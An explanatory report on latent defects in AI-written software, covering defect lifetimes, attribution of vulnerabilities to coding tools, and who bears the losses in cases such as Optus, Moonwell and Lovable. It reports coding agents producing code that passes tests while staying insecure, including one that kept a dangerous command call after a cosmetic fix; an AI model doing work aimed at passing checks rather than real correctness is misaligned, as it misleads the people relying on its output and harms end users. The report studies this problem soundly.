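# Delayed defects in AI-written software: who pays for them, and whether market discipline works

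## What would market discipline of AI coding tools require?

AI coding tools use an AI model to write or change software. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing. Newer ones, called agents, take a request in plain English, then write, run and test the code largely on their own. Buyers judge the code on delivery, mostly by whether it runs and passes its tests. Some faults surface only months or years later, when an attacker exploits them or the program has become expensive to change. The losses may then fall on people who never chose the tool. Economists and security researchers have argued for decades about whether sellers of ordinary software have enough reason to prevent such faults, and AI coding tools raise the question again.

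A breach at the Australian phone company Optus shows the pattern, although people wrote the code, before AI coding tools came into general use. *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* (Abbott, 2024) summarizes the allegations in a lawsuit over the breach by the communications regulator, ACMA. According to ACMA, a coding error in 2018 disabled the access check on an interface that could return customer records, and the error got through review and testing into production. In 2020 the interface became reachable from the internet, though nothing used it. In August 2021 Optus found and fixed the same error on its main website but missed the copy on a subdomain. In September 2022 an attacker found that copy and over three days collected the personal details of about 9.5 million people. *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*,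 from the federal privacy regulator, OAIC, says that some of the records included passport and driver's licence numbers. In iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, Optus confirmed the coding error but described a determined criminal who rotated through tens of thousands of internet addresses to pass for ordinary customers, whereas ACMA described the attack as simple trial and error.

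The broken check was a latent defect, meaning a fault that is present at delivery but that the checks at delivery do not reveal. Property law uses the same phrase for a fault that a reasonably thorough inspection before the sale would have missed. Feedback latency is the time from when a defect is written to when someone who could act on it learns of it. It was about three years for the Optus main site and four years for the subdomain, where the attacker found the defect before Optus did.

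Suppose an agent had written the 2018 change. A programmer asks for it, the agent writes it, all the tests pass and a colleague approves it. The company that sells the agent collects its fee and hears nothing more. Four years later, the change lets strangers obtain the customers' passport numbers. Current agents make mistakes of this kind. In one task from *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security flaws, the agent had to write code that served files only to registered callers. The code kept requests inside the right folder but let an unregistered guest get past the check on callers.

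### The claim in dispute

Market discipline is pressure on a seller to prevent harm because harm leads to lost sales, a lower share price, higher insurance premiums or damages. The argument that it works for coding tools is that buyers want working code and drop tools that write bad code, so a company cannot make money from these tools for long without making them reliable, even if nobody orders it to. In debates about AI safety, some people argue more broadly that competition to sell useful products makes AI systems in general trustworthy as a by-product.

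In *When the Vibes Are Off*, Kemper (2025) writes that the threat of liability and customers who switch to more careful developers could restrain vibe coding, the practice of accepting an AI's code without reading it, even without new legislation. But those customers buy finished software, so they put pressure on the company that sold the coding tool only if the software firm that loses their business blames the tool and replaces it. Kemper also has doubts about whether customers will switch to more careful developers, because they cannot fully judge how secure a product is and consumers often care more about other features.

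Economists call a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad a market for lemons. Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the standard example of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000 with only bad cars on offer. If buyers of coding tools cannot judge security either, a vendor that spends money on it cannot charge for it.

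### Why code looks like the easy case

Buyers of coding tools can judge most kinds of quality for themselves. A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects malformed code in seconds. Automated tests, which run a program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers, are often just as fast. An agent can run both and repair what fails before the programmer sees anything. Many buyers are programmers who use the tool daily and can set two tools the same task. Switching can be easy too. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran models from four other developers inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vendors also write software with their own tools, so they have to deal with some of the bad code themselves. A vendor is therefore unlikely to get away for long with faults that show up this quickly.

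The trouble is with the faults that these checks miss. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, arrange the possible checks in four levels:

- whether the code parses;
- whether it passes its functional tests;
- whether a static analyser, which scans code without running it, flags a serious weakness;
- whether an attacker could plausibly exploit it.

In everyday practice, checking often stops after the functional tests. In one case, an agent had to repair code that built an operating-system command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code still passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

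That agent was sloppy, but a diligent one can also produce defective code. Wu and colleagues gave agents specifications that never mention security, then graded the code with hidden tests. One task was to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports archives of data files. The model Kimi-K3 read eleven other files for context, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the whole program, wrote its own test, and fixed a bug that the test revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the parser it had picked will build any type of object that an uploaded file specifies. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, used a safer version of the same parser and passed every test.

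Wu and colleagues also found that agents did best on local defences, such as checking that a write stays inside its block of memory, which careful code contains anyway. The agents almost never supplied a rule that the request had left out, such as which data a response may reveal or which addresses a server should refuse to contact. Access checks, the kind of defence that failed at Optus, ranked in the lower half. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, three of the four models they retested improved a good deal, but those two unstated rules still ranked near the bottom.

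Quick feedback can even make code less secure. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote a program for handling web traffic. When the model had no tests to work from, 25% of attacks on the program succeeded. In one setting where it had tests and passed them all, 42% succeeded, though in another setting the figure was again 25%. The paper suggests that repairs aimed at the tests opened new holes in the same stretch of code. Agents often write the tests too, and *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) warns that generated tests can share the mistaken assumptions of the code they check.

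Technical debt also escapes the checks, because a program that carries it may work perfectly well today. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the metaphor when he compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) defines it roughly as shortcuts in design or code that save time now and make later changes more expensive or impossible. The extra work is the interest. Code that nobody will ever change again incurs no interest, so the size of the debt depends on plans for the code, which tests don't measure. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a model that hides a timing bug by inserting a delay. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) also counts correctness bugs and security holes as technical debt. The narrower sense is more useful for asking who pays, because debt in that sense falls mostly on whoever maintains the code,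 while a security hole can hurt strangers.

### From the tool to the victim

There can be a long chain of parties between the model that writes a latent defect and the person the defect hurts. The right-hand column uses the Optus breach as an example, assuming as before that an agent wrote the faulty change.

| Party | What it does | In the Optus example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | The lab whose model wrote the faulty check |
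| Tool vendor | Sells the AI coding tool | The company that Optus pays for the agent |
| Programmer | Asks for the code and accepts it | The employee who saw the tests pass |
| Employer or deployer | Puts the code into use | Optus |
| Software customer | Buys the finished software | Nobody, if Optus wrote the interface for its own use |
| End user | Relies on the service or has data in it | Current and former phone customers |
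| Public | Bears effects without using the service | Government agencies that reissue identity documents |

One company can appear in several rows. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code. But when a rival's model runs inside Claude Code, the developer and the vendor are different firms, and a buyer could direct a complaint to either.

The cost-bearer is whoever ends up losing money, time or data, or being injured, because of a defect. Costs can later shift to someone else. Optus customers had to replace identity documents, and iTnews reports that the company reimbursed 20,071 of them and was also covering government agencies' costs. Reimbursement can move costs back to the deployer, but moving them from the deployer to the tool vendor is a separate problem.

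An externality is a cost of a transaction that falls on someone outside it. Air pollution is the usual example, and *Information Security Economics* describes how researchers extended the idea to computers in 2000: someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet does not bear the full cost, just as someone who burns coal does not. Baltes and colleagues apply the word to the time reviewers spend checking code that others generated in moments. Whether a cost is external depends on which transaction is being considered. Optus customers had a contract with Optus, but they would have been outsiders to any deal between Optus and a tool vendor. Optus's own losses would not be external to that deal, but the vendor might still pay none of them, depending on what liability its contract disclaims.

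### Four conditions

For market discipline to prevent latent defects, four things have to hold:

1. Someone notices the harm in time.
2. Someone traces it to the tool.
3. The cost falls on someone who can punish the vendor.
4. The punishment costs the vendor enough to change what it does.

"In time" means while buyers are still choosing between tools and the vendor can still improve the faulty one. If an agent had written the Optus error, its vendor could have sold subscriptions for four more years before anyone complained, and would probably have retired the model by then. But buyers can get a warning before any harm occurs. A benchmark with hidden security tests can reveal a tool's tendency to write vulnerable code, and a buyer who reads the results can switch early.

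Attribution means tracing a failure to the code, and then the code to the tool that wrote it. In its case against Optus, the regulator traced the failure only as far as the code. Tracing code to a tool requires records. Baltes and colleagues note that agents already keep logs of prompts and changes, and at least one product attaches those logs to the resulting code. Pasting code from a chat window leaves no such log. Even with a perfect record, people could dispute who was to blame. In the imagined case, the agent broke the access check, but the programmer accepted the change and a colleague approved it.

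Anderson's general rule was to expect problems where the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. The paper's example is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

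The gap is wider with coding tools, because the people whose records leak are not the tool's customers and have no subscription to cancel. They can leave the phone company, and the phone company can drop the tool, but this disciplines the toolmaker only if each party passes the pressure on. The manager who picks the tool may hardly feel that pressure. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be poor from big-name suppliers, because that choice is the least likely to get them fired. A buyer who wants to switch also needs a better tool to switch to. On 252 of the 450 tasks that Wu and colleagues set, none of the six models wrote code that was both working and secure.

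The last condition concerns the size of the vendor's loss relative to the harm. Suppose a defect does $10 million of damage and the vendor loses only $50,000 of profit on a cancelled contract. The vendor's internalised share, the fraction of the harm that it ends up paying for, is 0.5%. It has reason to spend up to $50,000 on preventing the defect, and less if the loss is uncertain or years away, although prevention would be worth up to $10 million to society. Schneier on Security's *Information Security and Externalities* (2007) makes the same point about ordinary software, where manufacturers pay only part of the cost of their defects, and proposes liability to make them pay the rest.

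Bearing a small share of the losses may be enough to make a vendor prevent a defect when prevention is cheap. Training a model to prefer the safer parser in the Java example presumably takes little work. Training it to work out who should be allowed to see a record, when nobody has told it, looks much harder. The vendor also has to weigh any penalty against what it gains by selling early. Anderson argues that in software markets where the first popular product locks customers in, it is perfectly rational to ship now and get it right by version 3.

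## How long do defects in AI-written code take to surface?

How long a defect stays hidden depends mostly on what it takes to expose it. A crash happens when the faulty line runs, so if that line runs every day, the delay is hours or days. A security hole can remain for years in code that otherwise works, until someone looks for it. Code that is hard to maintain makes each change take longer than it should, so the defect has no specific date of failure.

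Repair times varied widely in individual cases. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* followed faults that AI tools had put into public projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. In ArchiveBox, a maintainer fixed code by Claude Code that silently ignored errors within hours of its introduction. In Intel's librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining the constant, and the bug was not fixed for more than three weeks. In Firecrawl, the agent Devin passed along a variable that did not exist, which crashes the program whenever that function runs. That bug lasted 42 days. Both are basic crash bugs, and they presumably lasted for weeks because few people ran the code. In December 2024, Devin also wrote a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program hanging forever if the other server never answers. It was still there when the researchers checked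 in 2026. These are times to repair, so somebody may have noticed the faults sooner.

### Security holes in human-written code

The best evidence on how long security holes last comes from research on code that people wrote before AI tools became common. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large 2017 study by Li and Paxson, which calculated the median lifespan of security bugs in each project. The median of those medians was 438 days. Non-security bugs lasted even longer, perhaps because many were too minor to be urgent.

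It is difficult to determine when a vulnerability was introduced. Researchers often use a method called SZZ, which traces the lines a fix changed back to the earlier change that wrote them. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) applied it to 549 Android vulnerabilities. Their average lifetime was 883 days on the lowest estimates and 1,350 days on the highest, with a very wide spread around both. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a vulnerability goes undetected for about four years, but warned that its method probably overestimates. Security notices often say that a vulnerability affects "version X and earlier", and GitHub counted all those earlier versions even when the vulnerability was introduced more recently.

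These figures predate AI bug-finding, which may have shortened the delay. They also leave out holes that have yet to be found or fixed, so the real delays are longer. If AI-written holes behave like the older ones, a hole that an agent wrote in July 2025 would typically be fixed between September 2026 and the middle of 2029.

### Why AI-written code is too young to judge

Code written in 2025 cannot yet have shown a defect that takes five years to appear. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Observation stops before the event has happened, so researchers know only that the delay is longer than the time observed.

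Counting only the defects that have already surfaced badly underestimates both how many there are and how long they take to appear. Suppose that agents wrote 100 security holes in June 2025, and that these surface at a steady rate over the following five years. The average delay for all 100 is two and a half years. But by December 2026, 18 months later, only 30 have surfaced, and their average delay is nine months.

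Survival analysis, a standard remedy, keeps the unfinished cases in the calculation. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used it in *Will It Survive?* to study how soon developers change lines of code written by AI agents. A line "survives" until somebody edits or deletes it. They counted a line still untouched at the end of 2025 as having lasted at least until then.

Survival analysis works for lines of code because researchers can see every line, whether or not anyone has edited it. They can't record latent defects as "still hidden" because nobody knows how many the code contains. The method also can't show what happens after the observation period, which is about a year at most in the studies of AI agents. A five-year study of today's code would cover more time, but it would describe tools that vendors had probably stopped selling.

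### Warnings that stay in the code

Researchers can avoid waiting for defects to surface by scanning code for known bad patterns, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* did. Its dataset holds 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes to a project) that carry the mark of one of five AI tools, from 6,299 public projects. The researchers ran static analysers on the affected files as they stood just before and just after each commit. They counted a warning against the tool only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. This gave 484,366 issues, which they then looked for in the latest version of each project. Of those they could track, 22.7% were still there, including 4,893 that were more than nine months old.

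The share of issues still present varied little with age, from 21.3% for issues less than three months old to 22.8% for those older than nine months. Developers may remove most issues early and seldom return to the rest. This is only a guess, though, because the older and newer commits may come from different kinds of projects.

Static analysers match code against a list of rules, many of which concern tidiness, so a warning doesn't prove that the code will fail. Code smells, such as unused variables, made up 89.3% of the issues. They can make a program harder to maintain without ever causing it to fail. Correctness problems, like the undefined variable in Firecrawl, made up 6.0%, and security issues made up 4.7%.

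Even the security warnings are often about a danger that does not exist yet. In one project, Copilot wrote a command to stop a system service and passed it through the operating system's command shell. This is dangerous if an outsider can influence the text of the command, but here the text was fixed. The line would become a vulnerability only if someone later added outside input to it. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and judged 85.9% to be genuine issues rather than false alarms, but they did not test whether the code would ever do harm.

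The scan misses some defects too. An analyser rarely has information about who is supposed to see a record, so it could easily fail to flag a missing access check like the one at Optus. The researchers also counted an issue as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

The study also doesn't compare AI-written code with human code. Developers often use AI without disclosing it, so the researchers doubted that they could reliably identify human-written commits. The 22.7% therefore can't show that faults last longer in AI-written code than in human code. But widely used scanners can find these faults on the day the code is delivered. If more than a fifth of them stay in the code, there is little reason to expect developers to be quicker to fix faults that no scanner flags.

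### Tracing a vulnerability back to a tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from the other end, with vulnerabilities that somebody has already found and published. It looks for those that came from an AI coding tool. As the Vibe Security Radar methods page describes it, the tracing works roughly like this:

1. Collect public security notices, including CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities), and find the commit that fixed each one.
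2. For the lines that the fix changed, look up which earlier commit wrote them. This is the SZZ method again.
3. Check that earlier commit for the mark of any of 40 AI tools, such as a line that names the tool as co-author or the email address of a bot.
4. Have a language model read the fix and the suspect commit, and judge whether the commit really caused the hole.

The latest count is 78 vulnerabilities from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical. One is in MyTube, where Claude Code wrote the faulty code. Someone who had not logged in could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password. As with the Optus error, the software failed to check who was making the request.

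Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the Radar found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March. Much of this increase must come from growth in the use of agents. But the count would rise even if usage stayed constant, because existing AI-written code gets older each month and more of its vulnerabilities have had time to surface. The Radar also can't yet contain any cases that were slow to surface. Claude Code's bot account dates only from March 2025, so any vulnerability traced through it must have surfaced within about a year.

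The Radar's 78 cases are fewer than two in a thousand of the 46,831 notices it scanned, but this ratio isn't a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. The Radar could trace a fix for only 24% of the notices, and closed-source software is missing. Even where there is a fix, code with no mark of an AI tool may still be AI-written. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* quotes Hanqing Zhao, who works on the Radar, as saying that Copilot's inline suggestions "leave no trace at all".

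Developers can also remove the marks. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security notices. AI tools appear to have written much of it, but most of the traces are gone and the Radar can confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimates from projects like this one that the true number is five to ten times what the Radar detects, which would now mean roughly 400 to 800 cases. The estimate is rough because developers of other projects may remove far fewer traces. Georgia Tech SSLab's own count is very likely too low, but it is not quite "a strict lower bound", as the lab calls it, because the tracing can also identify the wrong commit and produce false cases.

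The share of AI agents' commits that studies miss depends on the tool. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents. Such studies usually search by the agent's bot account, which turned up 28,154 commits for Claude Code. Searching commit messages for Claude Code's signature as well raised the total to 850,157, so the usual method had found 3.3% of them.

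OpenAI's Codex leaves most of its traces in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. Another dataset lists 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. Projects often squash a pull request into a single new commit when they accept it, which can erase the agent's name. Copilot's settings files appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot.

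This makes it risky to rank tools by their known vulnerabilities. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the Radar's cases, which Zhao attributes partly to their leaving the clearest signatures. A buyer who switched to the tool with the fewest entries might be choosing the one whose code is hardest to identify. A vendor worried about such rankings would have a reason to drop the signature.

The labels can also give an agent too much credit or blame. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 accepted pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to AI agents. The agent made all the substantial changes in 67% of them, the agent and a person both made substantial changes in 22%, and a person made them all in 6%. The rest were unclear. If a defect turned up in one of the mixed cases, the label alone wouldn't show whether the agent or the person had introduced it.

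Developers seldom record that an AI tool caused the bug they are fixing. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". The search covered 17 tools and found 914 commits to examine by hand. Its strict patterns would have missed looser wording, but that is still a tiny number for nearly four years of public activity.

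### What happens after a project accepts the code

A third group of studies examines how AI-written code fares after a project merges it (accepts it into the main version). Unlike the Radar and the static-analysis study, these studies compare AI-written code with human code from the same period, but their results conflict with one another.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines 46% more often. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses. A project needed more corrective work in the months after agents had contributed a larger share of its code, and some of that work fell to human developers. Agent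 code tended to create more maintenance work in projects that merged more changes without review.

More fixes could mean that agents write more bugs, or that people find the agents' bugs sooner.

Studies of reverts look more favorable to AI coding tools. A revert completely undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong. Khosravani and Mockus compared revert rates for three agents with those for people in the same projects. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) makes the same comparison for five agents over the 90 days after each merge.

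| Tool | Khosravani and Mockus: AI / human | Kraishan: AI / human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% / 1.6% | 10.5% / 11.5% |
| Aider | 0.17% / 0.90% | |
| OpenHands | 1.38% / 1.03% | |
| Codex | | 6.1% / 11.5% |
| Cursor | | 11.4% / 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | | 12.5% / 11.5% |
| Devin | | 14.5% / 11.5% |

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin clearly differ from humans. Claude Code's apparent advantage is based on 267 pull requests and could easily be chance. Kraishan's rates are probably so much higher because the study looked for any revert-like commit that touched the most-changed file, which may include reverts of someone else's work.

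Reverts mostly catch defects that surface quickly, because developers undo a change when it breaks something soon after the merge. If a vulnerability surfaces four years later, other code depends on the change by then, so developers are more likely to patch it than revert it. A low revert rate is therefore decent evidence against crashes but very little evidence against latent vulnerabilities.

The two studies also looked for signs of faults that nobody had reverted. Khosravani and Mockus checked which commit had last touched a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. Kraishan found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, the opposite of what Xia and Miller report. Claude Code was an outlier at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was also far larger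 than a human one. None of these studies assigned tasks at random, so people may have given agents the easy, well-specified jobs, which would make the agents look more reliable than they are.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. The agents' files received about half as many changes in the first month, though the gap narrowed after the third. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to the human files. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files. Sawada and colleagues point out that the agents' files may have changed less because developers avoid code they find hard to understand, or because some of the files never run.

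The studies disagree partly because they count differently. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project that accepts 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches again. Developers changed 91% of the human code if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. This problem affects their own data, where a single pull request supplies 41.6% of all the lines from Devin.

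Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such choices matter. They ran 88 versions of the same survival analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and what counts as a change. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, developers changed the agents' code later than human code, or there was no clear difference, except under one unusual combination of choices.

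For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the analysis choices. In comparisons across projects that treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in one project often change together, because one commit can touch hundreds of them. When the analysis allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a difference, about as many as when the labels were shuffled at random.

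The finding of extra bug fixes is also shaky, because counting corrective changes requires researchers to infer from each commit why somebody made it. Xia and Miller used keyword rules, with a language model for the unclear cases, and the results agreed closely with one author's own labels on 100 commits. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their data, they too found no clear difference in how long the code lasted, but their result on corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword rules on their own agreed poorly with human judgement. For example, they can mistakenly match "auth", a security term, inside the "Co-authored-by" line that many AI tools add to their commits.

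The evidence so far suggests that code from supervised agents doesn't need changing sooner than human code in its first year, but it's unclear whether it needs more bug fixes. The studies provide almost no evidence about defects that take years to surface, because none of them followed the code for long enough.

### Costs that have no date

Poor maintainability is even harder to catch, because no single event reveals it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 807 GitHub projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary, the projects sped up only temporarily, and lasting increases in code complexity and static-analysis warnings eventually slowed the work down. Sawada and colleagues put the long-term increases at 41% for complexity and 30% for warnings.

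Revert rates would not reveal such a slowdown, because developers revert a change when it breaks something, and needlessly complex code usually works. Suppose a team doubles its output with an AI tool without reverting a larger share of its changes. A manager who watched only those two figures would conclude that the tool had doubled output with no downside, and in the early months that might be right. But a year later, the team might be making 20 changes a week, each taking half an hour longer than it would have in simpler code. The team would then be losing ten hours a week, and nobody could tell when the loss began or which of the tool's thousands of changes caused it.

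## Who pays when AI-written code fails?

In the documented failures of AI-written code, the losses have fallen mostly on people who used the finished software, and sometimes on those who deployed it. One deployer offered to repay its users. Published accounts of the cases below mention no payment by a tool vendor. Often it is also unclear whether the AI tool or a person made the mistake, and until that is known, the vendor can fairly answer any complaint by saying that a person may have made it.

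### A wrong price at Moonwell

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending service where borrowers deposit one token as collateral and borrow another. If the price of the collateral falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. Moonwell gets its prices from programs called oracles.

In February 2026, one unit of the token cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. To get the dollar price, Moonwell's oracle had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a new configuration left out the multiplication and priced cbETH at $1.12. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident, the change went live on the evening of 15 February. Bots immediately began repaying debt about a dollar at a time, each time taking cbETH worth roughly $2,200.

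Moonwell's risk manager noticed the mistake after four minutes and cut new borrowing of cbETH to almost nothing. But the liquidations continued, because any correction to the oracle needed five days of voting and waiting. If the faulty change went through the same procedure, the mistake was publicly visible for about five days before it did any damage.

The change had passed several checks. GitHub Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the code, and 99.1% of the votes cast were in favor. Moonwell also had automated tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible. Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy said that automated tests should catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

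The change lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, but that doesn't prove Claude made the mistake. Rekt blames the AI for the error, yet the faulty price setting isn't on its list of Claude's contributions, which includes a check for negative prices. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and said even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had also taken on about $5.4 million of bad debt from wrong prices in October and November 2025. A buyer of coding tools who knew this might reasonably blame Moonwell's testing rather than Claude.

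The $1.78 million in the headlines is Moonwell's bad debt (loans that nobody is likely to repay), not the borrowers' losses. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers lost $2.68 million, an average of nearly $15,000 each.

The two figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the damage. Suppose someone has borrowed $1,500 against one cbETH, and a bot repays $1 of the loan and takes the token. Moonwell's method counts this as a loss of about $2,199 to the borrower. But the borrower still has the $1,500, and if they never pay it back, $1,499 of the loss ends up with Moonwell as bad debt.

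Moonwell proposed to fully repay the borrowers who had lost collateral. About $310,000, or 12%, would come from a treasury at once. The rest would come from Moonwell's income over the next year, so full repayment would depend on its future business. Holders of Moonwell's voting tokens had to approve the plan. It would shift the cost from users to the deployer, but not to Anthropic, which sells Claude.

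### Open databases in apps built with Lovable

There is little doubt that the tool made by Lovable, a Swedish company, built the apps, but there is a dispute about who was responsible for securing them. Customers describe a website or app in plain English and the tool builds it, so they may have no technical training. Many of the apps store their data with another company, Supabase, and a visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database. Database rules called row-level security determine which records each visitor may see. If these rules are missing or wrong, a stranger can edit one request and download everybody's records.

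Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found such a hole on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. The hole exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day, Palmer and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of them, about one in ten, had inadequate rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other online services. The scan covered only home pages, so it would have missed any holes behind a login.

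These apps had worked well enough for their owners to publish them and for Lovable to show them off. The scan didn't record when the owners had built them, so it's unknown how long the data had been open. What happened after the discovery is clearer:

- On 21 March, Palmer emailed Lovable, which confirmed receipt but, by Palmer's account, never gave a proper reply.
- On 14 April, another engineer posted that he had extracted people's debts, home addresses and secret keys from several showcased apps.
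- On 24 April, Lovable released a security scan, which checked whether an app had any row-level rules but not whether the rules worked.
- On 24 May, Palmer could still read Linkable's data, and could also add a record falsely marked as paid, although a Lovable employee maintained the site.
- On 29 May, the hole entered the public catalogue as CVE-2025-48757.

Lovable made no visible change in the month after a private warning, but it responded to public embarrassment within ten days. This is some evidence that vendors care about their reputations. But although customers could easily see that Lovable had added a scan, few could have told that the scan missed the problem.

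NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the official US entry for the vulnerability, marks it as disputed. Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. This argument has some merit, because Lovable can't know who should see a particular record unless the customer explains it. Wu and colleagues found that coding agents rarely work out such rules for themselves.

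But many of Lovable's customers wouldn't know they had to explain it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that Lovable had told customers that a site built with its tool was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, criticized the practice of connecting users directly to a database. He told Albergotti that this can be done safely, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low."

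The people in the databases lost their privacy, and the app owners risked bills run up by anyone who used their stolen keys. Neither Palmer nor Albergotti mentions any compensation. Lovable had to build the scan and received bad press, but it continued to attract investors and was later valued at $6.6 billion, according to the privacy site I Am Not the Product. The exposures may still have lowered that valuation.

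A similar dispute followed in 2026, when the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in an app on Lovable with more than 100,000 views, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*. A reversed login check blocked logged-in users and gave everyone else full access. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports 18,697 exposed user records, including 4,538 student accounts, and says that Lovable closed Khan's support ticket without responding.

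Lovable's security chief gave a different account in Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*. He said Lovable received a proper report only on 26 February and acted within minutes. He added that Lovable didn't host the database, and that users are responsible for following the advice from its security scans before they publish. If the scan did flag the backwards check, the app's owner deserves much of the blame. The students had no say in the choice of tool or the decision to publish.

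### A founder's start-up and Amazon's outages

A business that deploys its own AI-written code can bear the loss directly when that code fails. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of research and news on the practice, describes the case of Enrichlead, a paid online service. In March 2025 its founder, who had no technical background, announced that Cursor had built it with "zero hand written code". Within 48 hours, strangers were using secret keys the site had exposed and getting around its paywall. The founder soon shut the service down.

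The code had worked well enough to attract paying customers, and the founder's statement makes it unusually clear who wrote it. The founder lost a business and the customers lost a service. Cursor stood to lose perhaps one subscription, a tiny share of the total loss. Its paid plans cost between $20 and $200 a month in mid-2026.

The best-known outages linked to AI at a large employer are Amazon's, but no one has confirmed that AI-written code caused them. Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. Michels and colleagues put the loss on 2 March alone at about 120,000 orders. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour outage in which millions of customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts.

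Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that an internal briefing note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" in connection with the incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that such a reference was deleted before the meeting it was meant for. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

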